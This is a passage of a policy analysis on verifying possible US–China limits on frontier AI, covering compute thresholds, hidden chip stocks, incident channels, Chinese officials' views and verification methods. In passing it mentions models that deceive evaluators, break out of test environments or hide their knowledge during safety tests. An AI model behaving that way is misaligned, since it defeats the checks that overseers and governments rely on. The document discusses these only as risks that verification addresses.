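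Coe and Vaynman's history also suggests how such obstacles might be overcome. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check limits on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to just one production site, with a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership concluded that its military was resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987, although both knew that inspectors could miss some violations. Political change may also have helped. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she now argues that uncertainty from events like a change of leader can create an opportunity for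 arms control.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is similarly hopeful about AI and thinks new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, though each side would have to trust that the other's spies had not infiltrated the inspecting body.

AI is harder to verify than missiles in one respect. The missile sensor had to recognise a physical object, whereas checking many AI rules means inspecting weights, training data or code, which are themselves secret. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of who owns which chips is much less useful to a competitor than the models are. A rival could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. The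 trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is therefore a strong objection to rules about what a model contains, but a much weaker one to rules about how much compute a state has or uses.

### Limits that stop catching the danger

Rules about compute face a different difficulty, because dangerous models need less of it every year. The Institute for Progress says training efficiency may be increasing at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. At the chip speed assumed earlier, today's run would occupy about 23,000 chips for 100 days, while the equivalent run two years later would need only about 230 for the same period. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months, so the later run would be well below the scale they cover.

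The rate is uncertain, and a threshold lasts much longer if the rate is lower. The next table shows what would happen to the same run at the Institute's figure, and at a slower and a faster rate included only to show how sensitive the result is.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after two years | Chips for a 100-day run | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 10²⁵ | 2,600 | nearly 3 years |
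| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 230 | 16 months |
| 30 times | about 10²³ | 26 | 11 months |

The tenfold figure measures how much less pre-training a developer needs for a given level of ability, so it includes progress from further training, better data and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Part of the reduction comes from moving work out of pre-training, so a limit on total compute would weaken more slowly than a limit on pre-training alone. However, the table leaves out improvements in chips, which would further reduce the number of chips needed.

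These numbers are a problem for MIRI's draft agreement, which limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year for two years, a developer could match a model trained at that limit with only 10²² FLOP. The largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored could do that much training in two weeks. The draft's only safeguard against this is its ban on research into better training methods, and compliance with that ban is hard to inspect.

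Distillation is another way to get around a limit. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which avoids much of the expensive reinforcement learning that went into the stronger model. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese companies do this with American models, using very little of their own compute. A Chinese company could therefore obey a cap and still acquire some of the abilities of an American model trained above it. If the cap bound both countries, though, there would be no legal model above it to copy. Distillation is therefore a bigger problem for one-sided restraint, or for a cap with many exemptions, than for a cap that both countries obey. Small models also learn less from a large one, so a cap would limit what the copier could gain.

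Automated research might speed up efficiency gains. If AI systems packed two years of efficiency research into one, the compute needed for a given model would fall a hundredfold in a year, and negotiators would struggle to agree on a new threshold before it was out of date. The Institute for Progress doesn't treat this speedup as certain, because shortages of compute and diminishing returns could mean that even full automation only maintains the current pace of progress.

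Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argued in July that both Washington and Beijing wrongly treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability, with industries competing over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. But inspectors can count two of those inputs, compute and chip factories. The argument is stronger against the claim that a compute cap would control how armies use AI than against the claim that it would slow the training of the largest models.

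A related worry is that nobody can predict what a given amount of compute will produce. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* notes that new abilities can appear unexpectedly, which makes it hard to decide how often to inspect. It concludes that policymakers should go ahead anyway, partly because verification could be built into the chips. That would help with the timing of inspections, since a chip can report continuously, but it wouldn't show how much compute is dangerous.

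Baker and colleagues largely concede that thresholds become less effective over time. They think it is probably impossible to contain any particular capability forever, and that verification should concentrate on models at or near the frontier. States could then learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before less careful developers catch up. Governments could also lower the thresholds over time, restrict the making of AI chips, or limit costly experiments on new algorithms. Each of these measures has drawbacks. Each time a threshold is lowered, for example, inspectors have to watch more data centres, and more of the people who run them will have no interest in building a frontier model.

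On this view, a cap on compute gains time. At tenfold gains a year, that might be a year or two, which is worth a lot, but only if governments use it to build defences.

### What happens after a breach

Even if inspectors catch a violation, a government may do nothing about it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) claims in an August paper on arms control in general that Washington becomes so protective of the negotiating process that it is "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance", and that it then keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

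The payoff example shows how much this weakens deterrence. Let r be the chance that a detected breach brings a real penalty, and assume the cheat keeps its gain if no penalty follows. Then p × r has to reach 25% to deter cheating. If the other side penalises half of the breaches it detects, it has to detect 50% of all breaches. If it penalises only a fifth, even certain detection will not deter cheating. A government that doubts it would impose penalties should probably address that before paying for better sensors.

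Late detection is a separate problem. If the cheat keeps its whole gain of 10 even when caught, but still loses 30, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter it, which is not much higher than 25%. But if the secret lead also makes the cheat too powerful to punish, so that its loss falls below 10, cheating is worthwhile even if detection is certain. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for people who think a few months' lead could be decisive, who are often the people who most want an agreement.

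Besides the sanctions, cyberattacks and military strikes mentioned earlier, Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with proof of a breach could stop complying itself, or withdraw any security guarantees or shared benefits of AI that it had offered. Security guarantees are hardly relevant between the United States and China. Export controls are a weaker threat because the United States already uses them, although it could tighten them or offer to relax them in return for compliance. Strikes on a nuclear-armed country would risk a war far worse than most breaches. The most believable response is therefore to stop complying, since the injured state might want to resume its own work anyway, but this punishes the cheat only if the injured state can catch up.

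The evidence of cheating may well be ambiguous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating, and that a warning sign, such as unusual power use, appears 90% of the time if it is cheating and 10% of the time if it isn't. When the sign appears, the chance that the state is cheating is only 32%, so a government that retaliated at once would be wrong about two times in three. If a second, independent check of the same quality is also positive, the chance rises to 81%, and a third positive check raises it above 97%.

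This is a good reason to follow the gradual steps that Baker and colleagues recommend, from a request for clarification up to a temporary shutdown. They also suggest partial penalties while doubt remains. For example, the suspected state might have to switch off a tenth of its chips for a month, which an innocent state could survive. But gradual steps take time. In the earlier example, three checks of a month each would be fast enough if the agreement could tolerate six months of secret cheating, but far too slow if it could tolerate only twelve days. The checks may also not be independent, because a state that has prepared a cover story for the first has probably prepared it for the others.

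A country can also wrongly believe that another is cheating, as the United States did with Iraq. US intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden programmes successfully before, so a lack of evidence did not reassure them. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons. A country could make the same mistake with AI if it treated every refusal of access as proof of a secret training run.

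Coe and Vaynman's model also supports a reply to the sceptics. If inspectors could detect cheating at once without learning anything else, a deal would be worth making even with a rival that can arm quickly, and even if the response would be slow. Cheating would put both sides back where they would have been without a deal, with one of them arming in full view of the other. A slow response is dangerous because of the delay before detection and whatever the honest side gave up in the meantime. The honest side can give up less by keeping its chips, staff and unreleased models ready to resume work, but from outside this would look a lot like preparation to cheat.

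### Buying time with a lead

A lead over China is appealing in large part because it doesn't need China's consent. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China knows it is behind, especially in AI models and the hardware to run them, and so would gain from an agreement that slowed everyone else while it tried to speed up. If that is right, the United States would do better to pull further ahead and use some of the extra time for safety.

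The Institute for Progress, which gives the most detailed figures, estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. Their advantage in usable compute is only about tenfold, because China also buys, smuggles and rents foreign chips. The Institute estimates that this gives them a lead of about eight months in model capability. Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the compute advantage well above a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Preventing distillation might add about seven more months. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years.

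These numbers are reasonably consistent. If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth eight months, another tenfold might add about eight more, and the seven from distillation bring the total to 23. But the Institute's compute estimate relies on work it has not yet published, and the seven-month figure comes from an unnamed source in the American AI industry. A lead of over two years would require nearly every measure to succeed.

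Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as VOA reported after the September summit between the two countries. His description is less exact than the eight-month estimate but consistent with it, though it concerns China's belief more than the size of the gap. The Institute for Progress expects Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States only about four months to prepare when the institute published its report in August. A single figure for the gap can also mislead, because the same lead matters more in some fields than in others. The institute estimates that AI's abilities in cyberattacks double roughly every five months, so an eight-month lead means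 a threefold advantage in that field. The same lead might matter much less in fields that depend on factories or trained people, as Bauschard argued against Amodei.

A lead would let the United States slow down only until China caught up. If American developers worked at half of China's pace, and China's pace didn't change, an eight-month lead would last 16 months and a two-year lead four years. The lead might last longer, because China's pace would probably fall somewhat if its companies had fewer new American models to learn from. Once the lead was gone, the United States would have to speed up again or accept that China had caught up, whereas the parties to an agreement could keep renewing it.

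The lead could also disappear suddenly. The Institute for Progress says that American AI companies cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing their model weights, and a single theft could close most of the gap. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025. Meanwhile, many American communities are trying to block new data centres. A lead also does nothing to make American models safe, and being two years ahead of Chinese rivals would help little if an American company lost control of a model.

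A bigger American lead might make China more or less willing to negotiate. Amodei and the Institute for Progress expect it to strengthen the American bargaining position. McGuire's comment supports this view, since China would have less to lose by accepting limits if it no longer expected to catch up. But according to War on the Rocks, some arms control rested on both sides accepting rough equality and mutual vulnerability. That basis for restraint may be missing from a race that one side could win permanently. If China thought the United States was about to win such a race, it would have strong reasons to hide a project, steal a model, or distrust an American promise to slow down.

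So a longer lead is compatible with an agreement, and some of the main advocates of a longer lead want both. The Institute for Progress recommends export controls and verification research in the same report. It expects dangerous capabilities to spread eventually even if its measures work, and Chinese companies would then face the same risks as American ones. Some of its proposals would serve both aims. For example, a government register of who buys American chips would help enforce export controls and give inspectors a starting point for counting China's imported chips. Four years at half speed would provide almost enough time for the five years of work that Harack and colleagues thought data centre verification needed.

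The two aims can also conflict. Export controls encourage China to make more of its own chips, which would not appear in an American register. McGuire doubts that diplomacy can achieve much for now. According to VOA, he thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, but that further talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

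## US–China talks and Chinese views of verification

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risks on and off since 2024. They have talked mostly about accidents, misuse and weapons, and verification has hardly come up in public. But Chinese officials and scholars have made clear which kinds of checks they would resist. Chinese law already requires AI companies to hand over some of the evidence that a verified agreement would need.

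### The talks since 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for a year and a half, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China.

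When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* considered it significant that Washington issued no matching statement, and warned that worries about access and verification could undermine the talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

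Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks in September. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington. They agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", as the Chinese foreign ministry put it (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

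The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account was more cautious, mentioning human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

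The two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round went ahead or whether anyone raised verification. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. That would be a useful start, because nobody can verify a rule about safety tests until both sides agree on what counts as a test.

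### What an incident channel can show

If an AI agent built in China broke into an American hospital's computers, American officials would not know at first whether it was an attack or an accident. A quick, credible message from Beijing might stop them from retaliating. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that a channel for such messages doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share a vulnerability.

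Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the US and China could alert each other to serious AI incidents, each would need to make its large AI companies report them to the government. He said the two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel between them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm.

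Before the November meetings, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which calls for more than a hotline. It proposes rules on which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and with what information, and on what happens if a country doesn't report. A channel with these obligations would itself be an agreement that needs verification.

The channel would reveal little about whether a country was keeping to limits on AI development. A secret training run that goes smoothly causes no incident to report. If China reports nothing for a year, there may have been no incidents, its companies may have hidden some from the government, or the government may have hidden some from the United States.

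Incident reporting could provide some indirect evidence, because certain incidents leave traces in both countries. If American investigators traced ten break-ins to Chinese AI agents without disclosing them, and China then reported eight of them on time, that would be fairly good evidence that Chinese reporting works for accidents that reach American networks. The evidence would be much weaker if China confirmed the break-ins only after the Americans had announced them. Even a perfect record on these ten would be little evidence that China reports accidents inside its own data centres, which the United States can't see and China could hide at much less risk.

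A channel could also help when something looks suspicious. Baker and colleagues recommend that the checking side ask for clarification before doing anything more drastic, which requires a contact in the other government. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, includes consultation and a review after each incident. The reviews would give both governments practice in explaining technical evidence to each other, which any verified agreement would require.

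US–China talks depend on each side responding when the other makes contact. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times.

### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials have said more publicly about who should make the rules for AI than about how to verify compliance. They object mainly to safety measures that would also hold China back. On 14 September, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about the calls to slow AI development and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. The spokesman replied that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, an independent analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to Amodei's framing,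 not taking a position on any particular way of pacing AI.

The framing matters to Beijing because Amodei combines pacing with stricter export controls and other measures to preserve the American lead. The US government takes a similar approach. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Minh Phương (2026) reported in *Trung Quốc* that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for more cooperation on AI that month but opposed stretching the idea of security too far.

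An inventory of China's chips would help the United States check whether China was complying with a cap on compute, but it would also help American officials find smuggled chips and cut off the suppliers. China would probably want a promise that the United States would not use the inventory for that purpose. That promise would be hard to verify, because American officials could pretend to have learned about a smuggler from another source.

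China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated this after the September summit and called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump, by contrast, rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

A UN arrangement would have a clear advantage for verification because it could cover data centres outside the US and China. A purely bilateral agreement would give inspectors no right to enter a data centre in Thailand where a Chinese company rents American chips. A UN body could also act as the neutral inspector that Coe and Vaynman suggest. But it would involve far more governments in the negotiations, and the US and China might each worry about who else could see the inspectors' findings.

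### What scholars at Chinese state institutions say

Scholars at China's public universities, think tanks and advisory bodies help shape the debate there, though they don't speak for the government. Several published their views around the May summit, and AI Safety in China summarised those views.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University came closest to setting conditions for verification. She supports exchanges on model evaluation and incident reporting as long as they are reciprocal. She says China would not accept "being folded passively into" compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. She wants to limit cooperation to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems, and opposes treating civilian AI, cloud services or open-source models as security matters in general.

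Her first condition still allows inspections. An American team could visit a Chinese data centre if a Chinese team could visit an American one under the same rules, written jointly by the two countries. Her wish to leave cloud services alone is harder to satisfy, because cloud data centres contain many of the chips that a compute cap would have to cover, and a state could move a forbidden training run into one if inspectors could not go there.

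Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She would rather begin with narrow work, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint rehearsals of an AI crisis, and discussions of terminology. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and make it more detailed. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two countries should agree on red lines instead. He may well be right, but red lines would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to work out what each AI system does, while finding a single one would be enough to show that a total ban had been broken.

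The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, warned in May that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States have the capacity and resources to lead the world towards an effective response.

Other Chinese experts share some of the worry but reject the slowdown that Amodei and many other signers of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter have in mind. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new essays on 30 November. At a later forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals, according to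 *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Xue Lan of Tsinghua said that AI has already begun to improve itself, but he too would rather watch how models behave than slow their development.

Rules about how a model behaves may be easier for China to accept than limits on speed, but they are harder to verify. To check that no company runs a model that could change its own goals, inspectors would have to know about every model companies run and test each one for a property nobody can yet measure reliably.

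Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Aviation also has the international assessments mentioned earlier, so his comparison could be extended to include them.

### What China's own rules could prove

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese financial publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. China already has binding rules on this, which Zhao explained to The Indian Express.

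The rules cover companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Before launch, a company may have to pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. Regulators can examine the training data, the labels people added to it, and the algorithms. After launch, the company must control content, protect users and label what the AI produces.

A Chinese standards committee, TC260, released a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which deals more directly with the dangers that worry the letter's signers. It names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is only guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right to monitor a model throughout its training.

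If Beijing shared the results, the binding rules could help with two of the four verification tasks.

| Task | What the rules could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Information on training data and algorithms | A way for foreigners to test it |
| Properties | Security assessments of public services | Assessments of models that companies use only internally |
| Accounting | Little or nothing | Records of chip-hours |
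| Hidden sites | Little or nothing | A list of data centres |

The largest gap is internal use. If a Chinese company trains a powerful model and spends a year using it to design the next one, without offering a public service with it, the filing rules may never apply. Even a complete list of filed services would therefore not show whether China was keeping to a limit on automated AI research.

Zhao notes that the rules also become weaker for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Merely publishing weights may not count as offering a service to the public, and the developer can't withdraw copies once people have them. But open-weight models are the easiest kind for a foreign government to examine. American officials could download a Chinese model and run their own safety tests without asking China for anything.

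They could also count its weights, but they could not work out from that alone how much compute went into it. By the formula given earlier, training a model of the same size on ten times as many tokens takes ten times as much compute, and the number of tokens is in the company's records. Chinese regulators may be able to demand those records, but American officials would have to trust what the regulators told them or find a way to check it.

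### Regulators who answer to the party

Harack and colleagues' scheme, in which outsiders assess national regulators, works best if a regulator can report a violation that its own government would prefer to hide. China's main internet regulator is also an office of the Communist Party, so it can hardly contradict the leadership in front of foreigners. If a treaty required an independent regulator, China would have to change how it governs. It would probably either refuse or create a body that was independent only on paper.

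This is a good argument against relying on a national regulator's word, but a weaker one against agreements with China in general. The United States would have a milder version of the same problem, because its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. Nuclear inspectors treat a national authority's reports as the state's declaration and check them, without assuming that the authority is independent. Inspectors under an AI treaty could do the same.

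Party control could make some parts of verification easier. A government that can inspect any company's training data can order every company to admit inspectors. It would also be harder for that government to deny knowing about a large violation, which would strengthen Baker and colleagues' proposed duty to report breaches.

### A joint paper on how to check

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, released a paper by twelve researchers from China, the United States and Europe. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on lessons from past cooperation, examines how governments can turn goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The paper represents its authors and not their governments,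 but it shows that some Chinese scholars are willing to work with Americans on the details of verification.

Turning a goal into a checkable claim is harder than it may seem. "Developers should make sure that powerful models are safe before release" is a goal, and two governments could keep arguing about whether a company had met it. A checkable claim might be "The model that this company released on 1 June is the one that scored below 5% on this test of dangerous biological knowledge on 1 May." An inspector can look for specific evidence that this is false, such as signs that the company tested a different model or helped the model hide its knowledge during the test.

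Judging by their names, the three approaches differ in what the checking side has to trust: people, mathematics or equipment. With oversight, officials from both countries might watch the test and read the company's records. They would see a lot, but the company might hesitate to show them its secrets, and the other government would have to trust its own officials' judgement.

To prove that it installed the model that was tested, the company could calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights before the test. This is a short string of characters that changes if even one weight is altered, and it reveals practically nothing about the weights. If the file the company installs for customers in June has the same fingerprint, it is the file that was tested in May. But the fingerprint would not show whether the company was answering customers with another model.

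Infrastructure could fill that gap. A chip or a separate device in the data centre could report which file was in use, although each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the hardware. Shih and colleagues call the three approaches complementary. In this example, the fingerprint identifies the model, the device confirms that the data centre is running it, and human inspectors can check that nobody has bypassed the device.

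Some of the methods are more mature than others, and Shih and colleagues think practical arrangements will take more research, testing, and work with governments and companies. They also discuss how to do the research so that both countries trust the results. Having Chinese engineers help to design the checks would help to meet Cai's condition, since China would then have little reason to complain that the United States had defined them alone.

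The promise Bessent described after Shenzhen is still only a goal. Centrum.cz asks whether it would be enough for a commander to approve a whole operation, or whether someone would have to confirm every strike. If approving the operation is enough, a signed order might serve as evidence, though an army could write one afterwards. If every strike needs confirmation, inspectors would have to examine the weapons' software, which neither army is likely to allow.

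## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Inspectors can only check a data centre they know about. If China had a large stock of undeclared chips, it could train a forbidden model on them while every declared site passed every test.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think the success of verification depends on whether hidden computing capacity can be found. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. They compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found that these focused more on controlling known data centres than on finding unknown ones.

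### What 1% of a country's chips could do

A hidden stock can matter even if it is a small share of a country's chips. Suppose a state has 2 million chips about as powerful as the H100 and hides 1% of them, or 20,000. With cooling and other equipment, each might draw 1.4 kilowatts, which makes 28 megawatts (MW) in all. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that, then 90 days of work comes to

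20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is 60 times what MIRI's draft agreement would allow for a training run, and about 1.6 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Meta reported that the model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula given earlier.

The biggest developers use far more chips than this. xAI needed around 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3, according to Tom's Hardware. But 20,000 chips can still produce a model that rivals take seriously. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on exactly that number of Nvidia chips, supplied by Alibaba's cloud business. (Alibaba disputes the type of chip but not the deal.)

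How much a hidden stock matters also depends on the rule. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which 20,000 chips would take four years to reach. Much smaller stocks are useful for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a finding that researchers used less computing capacity than eight H100s provide to develop around half of the new methods in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Testing a method at full scale takes much more capacity, but a state with 20,000 hidden chips could run 2,500 of the smaller experiments at once.

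Hidden chips also become more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that freezes the frontier while compute keeps growing. As compute grows, a state that secretly breaks out can reach the frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In Gan's numerical example, cooperation lasts for nearly 19 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends that to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but it seems right that the danger grows over time under any agreement that freezes the frontier and leaves some chips uncounted.

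### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart think that following the chips would be a more reliable way to find hidden AI projects than searching for secret data centres. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks, so no state would want foreigners to visit them. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that the best chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

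To find undeclared chips, inspectors would record each chip's serial number at the factory and follow it through packaging, sale and installation. They would then visit the declared sites, compare the chips there with the register, and seek an explanation for any that were missing. Chips that report their own location might make some of these visits unnecessary, if the owner cannot tamper with them.

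Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. Accounting showed how many chips were unaccounted for and which company to question, but not where the chips were.

The main weakness is chips that companies sold before anyone kept a register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, but it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the chips whose owners are still unknown, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, or 50 times the hidden stock in the example.

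If the register works from the day of the agreement, the stock of hidden chips can't grow, so the search for old chips only has to succeed once. For China, the register depends on counting the chips its own factories make. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that any state could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. A more realistic worry is that a known factory secretly keeps back a small part of its output. Outsiders could estimate the factory's output from the supply of scarce inputs, above all memory, but inspectors would need access to the factory to be sure of the last few per cent.

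### How many AI chips China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the computing power that Chinese organisations get through every route. It gives the amounts in H100-equivalents (a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100).

| Route | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
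| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague working separately also arrived at about 2.8 million, by estimating how much compute Chinese AI models need. ChinaTalk still claims only that its figure is right within an order of magnitude.

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Huawei accounts for most of the domestic chips, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents. How well these chips perform in practice is less clear, although Meituan, a Chinese consumer internet company, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights entirely on Chinese-made chips (Fortune, 2026). In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit for now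 is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI expects to ease by 2028 as Chinese companies make more of this memory.

Chinese officials publish their own totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, which is 788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or the peak speed of about 790,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gave a total of 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. If the speech used the same measure, that is about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million total of ChinaTalk's first three rows. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since it is unclear which chips the officials counted.

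Smuggling is harder to estimate, and Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is well above ChinaTalk's. Epoch started with cases made public by prosecutors and journalists, which total nearly 300,000. Two of them, Megaspeed and an alleged scheme by employees of the server maker Supermicro, make up about nine-tenths of that total, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. To account for undetected cases, Epoch assumed that investigators discover about a quarter of all smuggling, partly because they discover similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. For a second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each might sell. Combining the two estimates gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

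Smuggled chips may also show up in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also found diverted chips in government records and trade data. It says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it looked at only six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents.

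These outside estimates help with export policy but are far too rough for verification. The range for China's total compute spans 3 million H100-equivalents, 150 times the hidden stock in the example. An error of just over 2% in the figure for domestic chips could hide 20,000 of them. Inspectors would have to start with China's own chip-by-chip declaration and use the estimates to judge whether it was plausible.

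### Chips rented abroad, and the claim about Kimi K3

The largest row in ChinaTalk's table counts chips outside China. Most are in South-East Asia, where Chinese companies build data centres or rent machines. ChinaTalk doubted that the companies could use these chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that distance should not prevent training, and that Chinese rules on exporting data were probably a bigger obstacle.

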